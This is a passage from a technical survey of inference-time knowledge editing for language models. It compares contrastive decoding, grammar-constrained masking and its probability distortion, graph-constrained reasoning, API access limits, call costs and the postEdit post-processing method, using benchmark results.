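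Bi, Ge and colleagues tested PromptCD on questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, with supplied texts that contradict the true answer. Mistral 7B's answers matched the text 46.2% of the time by default, 73.4% with the better of two special prompts and 86.2% with PromptCD. But for Llama 3 8B, one of the prompts produced matching answers slightly more often than PromptCD, at 74.4% against 72.7%. PromptCD still reduced how often the old answer appeared, from 41.4% with that prompt to 6.6%.

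PromptCD depends heavily on the cutoff. Bi, Ge and colleagues counted how often the output contained either the old answer or the new one, as a rough check that it made sense. For Llama 2 7B, it contained one of them 78.9% of the time with ordinary decoding, 77.8% with PromptCD and 30.7% with PromptCD but no cutoff.

The paper adds little evidence about knowledge editing itself. Its table of results with all edits in the store has exactly the same numbers as DeCK's, so they can't count as a second test.

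### Do stronger models resist edits more?

Bi, Ge and colleagues conclude that in-context edits fail more often as models become larger or better trained. With IKE, accuracy on MQuAKE-3K falls from 85.4% for Llama 2 7B to 63.8% for Llama 2 13B and 31.6% for Llama 3 8B. But only the two Llama 2 models differ mainly in size, and their scores are almost equal (20.7% and 19.4%) when the store contains all the edits.

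The paper's other tests don't show a consistent trend either. Qwen2.5 7B is among the newest of the four models tested. By default, it followed the supplied text more often than the other models on two sets of questions and less often than them on the third.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the effect of model size in *Better and Worse with Scale*. They put false statements such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before an unfinished sentence on the same subject, and measured how much this raised the logit of the false answer. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the increase fell from 9.69 for the smallest model (111 million weights) to 2.30 for the largest (13 billion). A second family showed the same trend. These were older base models, not trained to follow instructions, and the prompt contained no instruction to accept the statement.

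Instruction training seems to matter more than size. Shi and colleagues found that, with ordinary decoding, the larger base model in each of three families followed the swapped documents slightly less often than the smaller one. The instruction-trained FLAN-T5 followed them over 70% of the time, and its larger version did slightly better than its smaller one. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B correct texts about facts it did not know. The base version answered 59.5% of the questions correctly and the instruction-trained version 92.5%, though the base version also lost marks for adding extra words.

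Llama 3's low score on MQuAKE therefore probably doesn't come mainly from a failure to adopt single new facts. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often fall back on parametric knowledge alone when answering multi-hop questions. DeCK's gain of 23 points suggests that this happens during the reasoning, at tokens where the old fact is only slightly more probable than the new one. None of these experiments used a current frontier model, so how strongly such models resist edits remains open.

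### When the fact is not news to the model

A fact store will often contain facts that the model already knows, especially after the owner replaces the model with a newer version. Both runs then favour the right token, and the contrast can only reduce its lead.

Suppose a new model has already learned that Andy Burnham is prime minister. Without the stored fact, it gives "Burnham" a probability of 0.98 and "Starmer" 0.0005. With the stored fact, "Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister", the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, because the fact mentions Starmer. The log-probability of "Burnham" therefore exceeds that of "Starmer" by 2.89 with the fact and 7.58 without it. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the contrast changes this lead to $2.89 - 0.5 \times 7.58 = -0.90$, so the program writes "Starmer". A $\gamma$ below 0.38 would avoid the mistake. So would a cutoff of 0.1, since "Starmer" is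 only 6% as probable as "Burnham" with the fact.

A fact does less harm when it has no bearing on the next token, because the two runs then give the same probabilities. The contrast multiplies every lead by $1 - \gamma$, which leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. This matters for multi-hop questions, where some steps must still come from parametric knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues measured the damage. They first checked what each model knew, then gave it correct texts about 400 facts it had wrong and 400 it had right. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly, for base models:

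| Model | Unknown facts: ordinary | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 1$ | Known facts: ordinary | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 | 44.5 | 21.8 | 64.8 | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 | 90.8 | 70.5 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 | 77.5 | 25.8 | 86.0 | 73.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 | 85.3 | 66.0 | 93.8 | 92.0 | 72.5 |

CAD lowered accuracy on known facts in seven of eight cases. It also lowered accuracy on unknown facts, which it is supposed to help with. Ordinary decoding already followed most of the texts, so CAD had few answers to correct and many it could make wrong. Shi and colleagues had seen large gains partly because their base models followed few of the documents.

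These results don't transfer directly to DeCK. CAD has no plausibility cutoff, and PromptCD's results suggest that a cutoff prevents much of the damage. Each question also needed only one fact. Still, the results show that an editor should compare any contrastive method with a plain prompt on the model being used.

Several methods try to adjust the contrast to the amount of conflict. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) favours the supplied text at tokens where the text seems to conflict with the model's knowledge, and relies more on that knowledge elsewhere. *CoCoA* (2025) argues that a fixed strength corrects too much when text and model agree and too little when the conflict is subtle, so it sets the strength at each token. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, both methods still did worse than ordinary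 decoding on known facts, though they note that CoCoA's released code contrasts more strongly than its published formula. AdaCAD, which uses a contrast close to zero when the two runs nearly agree, stayed within four points of ordinary decoding on three of the four models but lost 16 points on Llama 3.

### When one token does not settle the answer

A contrast affects every choice the model makes, including whether to stop. If the supplied text slightly raises the probability of continuing after the answer, the contrast amplifies that increase. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B answered "Sudan" under a mild setting, but with CAD at $\alpha = 1$ it also copied the rest of the sentence from the text. Qwen2.5 7B instead stopped too early, cutting "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander".

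LightEdit avoids these errors because it applies its rule only to the first token. Jung and colleagues found that extending the rule to all tokens lowered reliability on zsRE from 0.954 to 0.848. But a first-token rule can only help if the first token distinguishes the new answer from the old one. If an edit changes someone's university from the University of Chicago to the University of Michigan, both answers start with "University" and differ only two tokens later, where LightEdit no longer intervenes. A model might also begin either answer with "He attended", so the first token would again be the same.

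LightEdit's tests largely avoid the second problem, since the example prompt tells the model to use the new information and answer "with one token". A reasoning model would be much harder, because LightEdit's rule would change only the first word of its reasoning, and the model could still return to the old fact later. DeCK applies its contrast throughout the text, so it can act at the token where the old and new answers diverge, but it also disturbs many tokens that need no correction.

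### True and false facts look the same

The contrast also strengthens false facts. Jiang and colleagues gave models misleading texts about facts the models knew, such as a text in which Lyon is the capital of France. Without any text, the four base models answered 72% to 94% of the questions about these facts correctly. With the misleading texts, they answered 1% to 5% correctly under ordinary decoding and less than 1% under CAD at $\alpha = 1$.

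Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, also moves the probabilities back towards parametric knowledge whenever the model's top token is no more probable with the text than without it. This raised accuracy with misleading texts to between 16% and 33%. With correct texts about unknown facts, accuracy rose for Llama 3 8B but fell by two to four points for the other three base models, and by 18 points for the instruction-trained Llama 2 13B.

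Resisting a false text may not be an improvement for knowledge editing. A misleading text about the capital of France has the same form as an invented edit in MQuAKE, which editing methods are supposed to follow. Token probabilities show how strongly a text conflicts with what the model learned, but not whether the text is a genuine update, an invention or a mistake.

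## Can a hard constraint force the right fact into the text?

A contrast makes the new answer more likely, but the model can still write the old one. Masking gives some tokens a probability of zero, which can guarantee that the model never writes the old answer, but the model may still write a different wrong answer.

### How masking works

The editor first defines a set $L$ of permitted outputs. This can be a list of answers or a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid strings. A common choice is a JSON schema, which specifies the fields of a data record and the values each field may take.

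Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\ \mathbf{1}[\,y_{\le t}\text{ begins some output in }L\,]}{Z(y_{<t})}$$

Here $p$ is the model's own probability and $Z(y_{<t})$ is the total probability of the tokens that remain. If the permitted answers are "North America" and "Asia", the first token must be "North" or "Asia". After "North", the only token left is "America", followed by the token that ends the text.

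The guarantee follows by induction. The empty text is a prefix of some permitted output, and the mask allows only tokens that keep the text a prefix of one. The program allows the end token only when the text is itself a permitted output, so every finished output belongs to $L$, although the model can still run out of time or tokens before it finishes. DeepEdit's prompted verifiers give no such guarantee, because they can misjudge a step.

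*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (Geng, Josifoski and colleagues, 2023) used masking to extract facts from text as triples. The grammar limited subjects and objects to 2.7 million Wikidata entities and relations to 888, far more names than a few examples in a prompt could convey. The grammar also changed with the input. For the word "DC" in a sentence about electricity, it permitted only the entities that "DC" might refer to, such as "Direct current". An editor could similarly build a list of permitted answers from the facts retrieved for a question.

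### What the guarantee leaves open

If the list of allowed answers contains only one, masking forces it into the text, but something other than the model must already have worked out that answer. When the list contains several, the model chooses among them using its own probabilities, which come partly from outdated knowledge.

Masking an outdated answer can leave another wrong answer as the most likely one. In the softmax example, the three candidates for British prime minister have probabilities of 0.84 for Starmer, 0.11 for Sunak and 0.04 for Burnham. If an editor who knew only that Starmer had left office masked his name, the model would write "Sunak" 73% of the time and "Burnham", the correct answer, 27% of the time.

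The text around a masked answer may not fit it either. Suppose the model reasons freely about the writer of *1984*, concludes that Orwell died in London and is about to answer "Europe". If the mask permits only "North America" and "Asia", the model will output one of those, even though the reasoning before it supports "Europe".

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari et al., 2026) illustrates a related problem. A model's most probable words, "great" and "huge", are both outside the grammar. The most probable permitted word is "real", which leads to "real disaster", although the correct output is "major success".

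### Keeping the reasoning inside a knowledge graph

A mask can also cover the reasoning, if the permitted outputs are chains of facts. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, do this with paths in a knowledge graph. Their method, GCR, has four steps:

1. Starting from the entities in the question, a program collects every path of up to two hops.
2. It writes each path as a string, splits the strings into tokens and stores them in a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a branch.
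3. A small language model writes a path under a mask that allows only tokens on some branch of the trie. The mask is then switched off, and the model writes a possible answer. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once, produces ten such pairs.
4. A larger model reads all ten and gives the final answers.

For a question $x$, a path $w$ and a possible answer $a$, step 3 uses

$$P(a \mid x, w)\ \prod_{i} P(w_i \mid x, w_{<i})\ C(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

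where $C$ is 1 if the tokens so far begin a stored path and 0 otherwise. The answer's own factor has no $C$, so neither the possible answer nor the larger model's final answer has to match a path.

Luo and colleagues did not test edits, but an edit to the graph would directly change the constraint. If an editor replaces London with Bucharest as Orwell's place of death, no path can contain the old fact. The chain from *1984* to Orwell, Bucharest and North America has three hops, so the trie would have to be one hop deeper than theirs. The graph must also contain every fact in the chain, including the author's name, which DeepEdit can take from the model.

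Luo and colleagues tested GCR on WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions about facts in Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. With GPT-4o mini as the larger model, at least one of GCR's answers was correct for 92.2% of WebQSP questions and 75.8% of CWQ questions. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 90.7% and 69.5%. GCR scored 74.1% and 61.7% on F1, which also penalizes wrong and missing answers.

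When GCR's answer was correct, the path behind it was always in the graph, as the mask guarantees. On CWQ, the mask mostly made the stated reasoning checkable. Without it, accuracy hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a real path. On WebQSP, the mask improved both the answers and the reasoning. In one WebQSP example, the unmasked model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama.

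A real path can still be wrong for the question. When asked to name the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, GCR followed a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but the path shows only that she is Thomas's parent, not that she is married to Ferguson. The same two relations could also lead back to Ferguson.

Choosing a good path takes training. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the paths without fine-tuning, GCR scored 28.3% on WebQSP, well below the 59.3% that ChatGPT, the larger model in this test, reached without a graph. Fine-tuning the same small model on questions paired with paths raised GCR's score to 92.7%. The mask was in place both times. GCR's path-writing model is therefore not strictly frozen, although it needs no retraining when the graph changes. GCR raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 79% to 85% with a common-sense graph it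 had not seen in training, and from 64% to 66% with a medical one.

The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several later methods that change what the mask checks. Decoding on Graph updates the trie while the model writes, FiDeLiS also scores how relevant each candidate is, and OntGQA requires entities and relations of compatible types. Conformal Path Reasoning returns a set of paths with a statistical guarantee of coverage, under assumptions about how similar new questions are to earlier ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that in all of these methods, fitting the intended question remains a separate requirement for a path.

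### Why masking distorts probabilities

Masking can distort a model's preferences among the permitted outputs, even when those preferences are sound. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a grammar that permits only 00000 and the sixteen five-bit strings that start with 1.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, work through the case in which the model gives all 32 five-bit strings the same probability, 1/32. Since 17 of them are permitted, each should get

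$$p(y \mid L) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y')} = \frac{1/32}{17/32} = \frac{1}{17}$$

With masking, the model picks 0 or 1 first with equal probability, because either can begin a permitted string. After a 0, the mask allows only zeros, so the model has to produce 00000. That string therefore appears half the time instead of one time in 17, and each of the others appears one time in 32.

The general reason is that masking divides by $Z$ at every step:

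$$q(y) = p(y)\prod_t \frac{1}{Z(y_{<t})}$$

For a string that starts with 1, the mask removes nothing, so every $Z$ is 1. For 00000, the mask removes half the probability at each of the last four steps, so the string gains a factor of $2^4 = 16$. The more an output goes against the model's probabilities along the way, the more masking inflates it.

To condition correctly, the program would have to weight each token by its prospects:

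$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, L) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\ c(y_{\le t})$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the model, continuing without a mask, would produce a permitted output. It is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which gives the correct odds of 1 to 16. But computing $c$ exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, which is rarely feasible.

Park and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1. The model produced one about 90% of the time without a mask and 30% of the time with a mask, because masking often led it to output 00000.

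### The same problem with facts

Suppose a question has two permitted answers, "North Korea" and "Australia". The model gives "North" a probability of 0.7, because it is heading for "North America", and "Australia" the remaining 0.3. After "North", it gives "Korea" only 0.01. Masking leaves "Korea" as the only option there, so the output is "North Korea" 70% of the time. The correct share is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.01}{0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3} = \frac{0.007}{0.307} \approx 2.3\%$$

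Greedy decoding makes matters worse, since it always takes "North" and so always ends with "North Korea".

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of outdated knowledge. A programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library needs the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, at 57.44%, is the old function name, `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has. The new name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is second at 19.21%. A mask that permits only existing functions still lets the model write `matrix_`, because other function names start that way. The mask then blocks `rank`, and the model usually writes `matrix_power` instead, which computes something else and whose probability rises from 0.20% to 57.70%.

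When the list of permitted answers is short, the program can fix this by computing the model's unmasked probability for each complete answer, here 0.007 and 0.3, and comparing them. This takes roughly one run of the model per answer, so it won't work for millions of entity names or for a grammar with infinitely many outputs.

### Remedies and their costs

Rejection sampling is the most direct remedy for larger sets. The model writes without a mask, and the program discards outputs until one is permitted. The results have exactly the right probabilities, and the Korea example takes about three attempts on average. But sampling can take very long when the model rarely produces a permitted output. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 fitted the grammar.

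Park and colleagues call sampling with the correct probabilities **grammar-aligned decoding**. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes after each beginning. Once it has generated "North Korea", it has recorded that only 1% of the probability after "North" leads to a valid output, and the next output is "North Korea" just 2.3% of the time. The first output, however, is as distorted as with plain masking, which is a serious drawback for someone who needs only one answer. ASAp can also learn slowly, and on some of Park and colleagues' tasks it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the number of invalid strings to discover can grow exponentially with the text's length.

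**MCMC sampling** (Markov chain Monte Carlo) improves a single output over several rounds. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked output $w$, cut it off at a random point and let the model write a new ending under the mask. In the simplest version, which rewrites the whole output, the program accepts the new text $w'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(w')\,q(w)}{p(w)\,q(w')}\right\}$$

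In the Korea example, $p/q$ is 0.01 for "North Korea" and 1 for "Australia". The program therefore always accepts a move to "Australia" and accepts a move back only 1% of the time. The share of "North Korea" falls from 70% to 49% after one round and 4% after ten. Every intermediate text is a permitted output, so the program can stop at any time, but each round requires another full or partial generation.

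**AdapTrack** can revise earlier tokens while the model is still writing. When the mask blocks most of the probability, the program recalculates how likely those tokens should have been and may replace them. After "North", it finds that only 1% of the continuations are permitted. It keeps "North" with probability $0.023/0.7 \approx 3.3\%$ and otherwise switches to "Australia", which gives exactly the right result here. In general, Li and colleagues prove that the output follows the model's own probabilities given what the program has seen so far. On a test with renamed functions in TensorFlow, another programming library, accuracy was up to 4.6 times that of masking. On real code with the same functions, the largest gain was 39%. The drawback is that the model has to discard and rewrite text, and the program has to keep a record of every beginning it has tried.

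**SHIM**, a method by Özgü and colleagues, prepares the correction in advance. They let the model write 1,000 texts without a mask and train a small classifier to predict, from the current position in the grammar and the next token, whether a text will be valid. During masked decoding, the program multiplies each token's probability by this prediction, which it uses in place of $c$. The table shows averages over 14 grammars for formulas about bit strings. The middle column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far a method's probabilities are from the correct ones (zero is a perfect match).

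| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, simple classifier | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM was less reliable on database queries, where plain masking came closer to the correct probabilities on one of the four tested. Training the classifier takes at most five minutes but must be repeated for each model and grammar. SHIM therefore suits a format that a company uses thousands of times, whereas a list of permitted answers that changes with every question would need new samples and a new classifier each time.

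Tuccio and colleagues instead train the model to do well under a grammar by adding small sets of new weights. This raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over greedy masked decoding and requires no extra computation when the model is in use, but the model is no longer frozen.

### When the right answer is not on the list

Correct probabilities don't help if the constraint excludes the right answer. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied this with a mask for the programming language TypeScript that wrongly rejects some valid programs. Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the mask and 72.3% with it. After the mask blocked a valid continuation, models often produced improbable text and ran out of time or tokens.

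In further tests with grammars alone, a complete grammar raised the number of correct programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incomplete grammars lowered the number by up to 97%.

A list built from a fact store can easily be incomplete. It may contain "USA" when the model is about to write "United States", or it may lack an answer that is stored only in the model's parameters. For the question of who created Microsoft's ASP.NET MVC Framework, the search returned only a fact about a charity in the Netherlands. A mask built from that fact would force the model to give the wrong answer, "Netherlands". The editor can reduce this risk by adding an option such as "none of these", but then the model has to select it when no listed answer is right.

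### What a required format costs

Masks usually come with instructions to answer in a particular format, and those instructions can also lower accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the loss for ten models in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics, science and logic questions, first in free text and then as a change in percentage points.

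| Model | Free text | Format requested in the prompt | Format also enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
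| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

For the six open models at the top, most of the loss comes from the request in the prompt. Correcting the mask's distortion would therefore recover only a small part of it. The three newest closed models lose nothing when the prompt merely asks for a format. GPT-5.4 nano does badly under a mask, but only in formats other than JSON. (For Claude and Grok, masking was available only for JSON.)

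Much of the loss disappears when the model answers freely first and puts the answer into the required format afterwards. On writing tasks, asking Qwen3 32B for LaTeX directly lowered its quality score by 6.8 points, while converting a finished text to LaTeX lowered it by 0.5. Letting a model think at length before giving a formatted answer also helped on the reasoning questions.

A drawback of this advice for knowledge editing is that if the mask applies only to the final answer, the model can still return to the old fact in the free reasoning before it.

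## What access and how much computation do these methods need?

A mask works only if a program can intervene before the model picks each token. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can do this. Customers of a commercial service can use only the controls it offers, and these have become fewer since much of the editing research was published.

### Four kinds of access

| Access the editor needs | Methods |
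|---|---|
| Text only | In-context editing, SCR, IRAKE, DeepEdit, postEdit, rejection sampling |
| Continuation of a partly written answer | MeLLo in its original form |
| Token probabilities and influence over the next token | CAD, DeCK, PromptCD, LightEdit |
| The full decoding loop | Masks with custom rules, ASAp, AdapTrack, SHIM |

Some methods fit more than one row of the table. MeLLo inserts a retrieved fact into the model's unfinished text and has the model continue, but a program could instead send the whole chain in a new message and ask for the next part. GCR needs access to the full decoding loop only for the small model that writes its paths, so the larger model that gives the final answer can be a black box.

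A program could also imitate DeCK from outside the model if a service returned token probabilities and continued partial answers. Each token would take one call with the edit and one without, so a 50-token answer would take 100 calls.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). In *Using GPT-6*, as of November 25, 2026, OpenAI tells users to remove both settings whenever a GPT-6 model reasons. Users can switch reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. This suggests that the first three may still return token probabilities with reasoning off.

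Where OpenAI does return them, it gives at most the 20 likeliest tokens at each position, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* as of October 4, 2026. A new answer may well be missing from that list when the model runs without the edit. The program could then use the probability of the 20th token, $v_{20}$, instead. The missing token $v$ cannot be likelier than that, so

$$-\gamma \log P_{\text{without}}(v) \ \ge\ -\gamma \log P_{\text{without}}(v_{20})$$

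and the substitute can only make the contrast too weak for the new answer, never too strong.

The same reference describes logit bias, a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token. In the example with three candidates for prime minister, adding 4 to Burnham's logit would raise the name's probability from 0.04 to 0.71. But the editor has to know the answer already, and the bias applies throughout the text, so the name could appear where it doesn't belong. OpenAI warns that support for such settings differs by model, and its GPT-6 guide does not mention logit bias.

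Structured output is more widely available. OpenAI lists it as a feature of GPT-6 Astra, and Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes it for Claude models including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. The customer supplies a JSON schema and the service makes the output fit it. A schema that lists the permitted answers would have much the same effect as a mask, provided the service supports such lists. OpenAI's strict mode, for example, accepts only part of the JSON Schema standard. The customer can supply a new schema with each call, but cannot change it while the model is writing or correct the distortion that masking causes.

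Getting a model to continue a partial answer has become harder. OpenAI's old Completions interface continued any text it was given, but OpenAI does not support it for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic calls it "prefill" when a request ends with the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Models without this feature return an error. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an April 2 release note from Agno, which makes software for AI agents, Claude 4.6 and all later models lack this feature. That presumably includes Claude Fable 5.1, which is newer than the note.

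DeepEdit doesn't need prefill, because its program can send the reasoning chain as ordinary text and ask for one more step. The model then reads the chain as the user's text, and it might question an invented fact more readily there than in the middle of its own reasoning. DeepEdit's published tests, all on older models, don't establish whether it does.

### Reasoning out of sight

Many current models reason before they answer, and customers usually can't read that reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, as of June 2026, GPT-5.5 customers could request a summary of the reasoning but not the reasoning itself. They still paid for the reasoning tokens as output, and a response could use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks.

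A program can check a model's reasoning steps only if it can read them. If a model with hidden reasoning is asked the question about the writer of *1984*, it can go from Orwell to London to Europe and return only "Europe". That answer mentions neither Orwell nor Bucharest, so it is of little use for searching the fact store. A summary of the reasoning might mention London, but the model would already have produced its answer by then.

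The program can avoid this by asking for one step per call. The model may get as far as Europe in its hidden reasoning before it writes "George Orwell died in London", but the program receives only that sentence. The program then replaces it with the stored fact and starts the next call from the corrected chain.

This works properly only if the model no longer sees its earlier reasoning. In a conversation with Claude, a customer's program sends the encrypted reasoning blocks back with every message, and one of them could contain the conclusion "Europe". For some accounts and models, Anthropic also returns an error if anything before such a block has changed, as it would when DeepEdit backtracks. Starting a new conversation for every step avoids both problems.

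Since September 3, 2026, OpenAI has also let programs interrupt GPT-6 Astra by sending it further instructions while a response is in progress. A program could watch the visible text and send a correction as soon as a statement contradicts the store. But the model may not follow the correction, so this is a better-timed form of in-context editing.

Open models don't have this obstacle. The programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026 that reasoning is ordinary text that a parser routes into a separate stream. Anyone who runs gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, can read that stream, and could therefore check or mask it like the rest of the output.

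### Counting the calls

One step per call is expensive when every step also needs checking. In DeepEdit, the model proposes a step, the program retrieves $N$ facts, and each of the $N + 1$ candidates may need four checks. If every check is a separate call, a chain of $r$ steps without backtracking takes at most

$$r\,[\,1 + 4(N + 1)\,]$$

calls. With $N = 3$, a step takes up to 17 calls and a four-hop question up to 68. If the line that states the answer counts as a fifth step, the maximum is 85. MeLLo needs about five calls for four hops, because the model can give its verdict on one fact and write the next subquestion in the same call.

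A careful program would use far fewer than 68. It could test the highest-ranked fact first, stop at the first candidate that passes, and leave the others untested unless it has to backtrack. It could also detect a repeated fact by comparing strings, since the facts in the chain are exact copies from the store. If coherence is the first test that needs a model, the worked example about *1984* comes to 22 calls:

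| Iteration | Proposal | Checks on stored facts | Checks on the model's own step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 (all fail on coherence) | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 (the Orwell fact passes) | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 (the Bucharest fact passes) | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 (the Berlin fact fails) | 4 | 6 |

The drawback is that these calls can't all run at once. The 16 checks in a full step don't depend on each other, so a program can send them together and wait only as long as the slowest takes. Four steps then take eight rounds of waiting, although the customer still pays for 68 calls. OpenAI's Decisions service, which became generally available with GPT-6 Luna on October 22, 2026, might also reduce the number of requests. It allows up to 400 questions per request, so one request could include all the checks for a step.

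The price depends mostly on which model does the checking. If each call uses 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, most of them hidden reasoning, 68 calls cost about $1.36 at OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6 Astra ($10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens). Using GPT-6 Luna for the 64 checks, at a hundredth of those prices, lowers the total to about 9 cents, but the saving is worthwhile only if Luna's checks are accurate enough.

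### Time per edit and time per answer

With $N = 3$, DeepEdit's average of 3.9 steps could mean 66 calls, yet Wang and colleagues report that it took only about a third of MeLLo's time when both ran on a server with three A6000 graphics cards. They don't report the number of calls or state whether the "generation time" includes the verifiers. Verifier calls can be quick because each writes only a word or two, but each must also read a prompt with four worked examples. Over a network, every call also adds a delay that a local test doesn't measure.

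Ren and colleagues measured a broader trade-off between the time an edit takes and the time an answer takes. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 edits from zsRE and answers of 50 tokens:

| Method | Seconds per edit | Seconds per answer | Reliability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR (retrieved text in the prompt) | 0.00 | 1.75 | 84.8 |
| AlphaEdit (changed weights) | 14.07 | 0.83 | 74.0 |

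AlphaEdit saves 0.92 seconds per answer, so about 15 answers make up for the time an edit takes. On time alone, changing the weights suits a model that answers many questions between updates, although AlphaEdit was less reliable. SCR's delay hardly depends on how many facts it retrieves. With 1,000 facts in the store, retrieving ten facts instead of one raised the time per answer from 1.74 to 1.81 seconds.

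None of the methods that Ren and colleagues compared did well on both measures, and DeepEdit is very slow to answer. At 0.83 seconds per call, 68 sequential calls would take 56 seconds, the careful program's 22 calls would take 18 seconds, and eight parallel rounds would take about 7 seconds. These figures are probably too high for checks that return one word, and too low for models that reason at length before each reply.

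Contrastive methods fall in between. They run the model twice for every token, which roughly doubles the computation, but the two runs can happen in parallel if the hardware has capacity for both. LightEdit needs the extra probabilities only at the first token.

### Correcting the finished answer

An editor who can see only the model's text output and can't make dozens of calls to it can correct the answer after the model has written it. postEdit, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes this approach. The paper was published at the ACM Web Conference as *Assessing and Post-Processing Black Box Large Language Models for Knowledge Editing* (2025), but the results below come from the 2024 version.

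For each question, postEdit makes one call to the black-box model. A smaller model on the user's side, the post-editor, then reads the question, the closest stored edit and the original answer. It outputs a special marker to leave the answer unchanged. postEdit uses only the returned answer, so it also works when the black-box model's reasoning is hidden. The user has to wait for the complete answer before the correction can begin.

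The post-editor in the main tests was Llama 2 7B, which needed training once but not again for each new fact. To build the training data, Song and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to questions about edits and had GPT-4 rewrite them with as few changes as possible. They kept only the rewrites that passed both their string-based and meaning-based tests of editing success. For unrelated questions, the training target was the marker.

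The table compares postEdit with three other ways to edit ChatGPT without access to its weights. "Plain prompt" puts the edit before the question, IKE adds worked examples, and SERAC uses a separate model to answer questions that seem to concern an edit. Each score is an average over direct questions, rewordings and unrelated questions. "Wording kept" measures how much of the original phrasing remains, ignoring the edited object.

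| Method | CounterFact: strings | CounterFact: meaning | CounterFact: wording kept | zsRE: strings | zsRE: meaning | zsRE: wording kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 78.6 | 76.5 | 20.4 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 42.7 |
| IKE | 88.5 | 87.7 | 22.0 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 21.3 |
| SERAC | 93.0 | 92.7 | 56.4 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 78.0 |
| postEdit | 97.0 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 97.3 |

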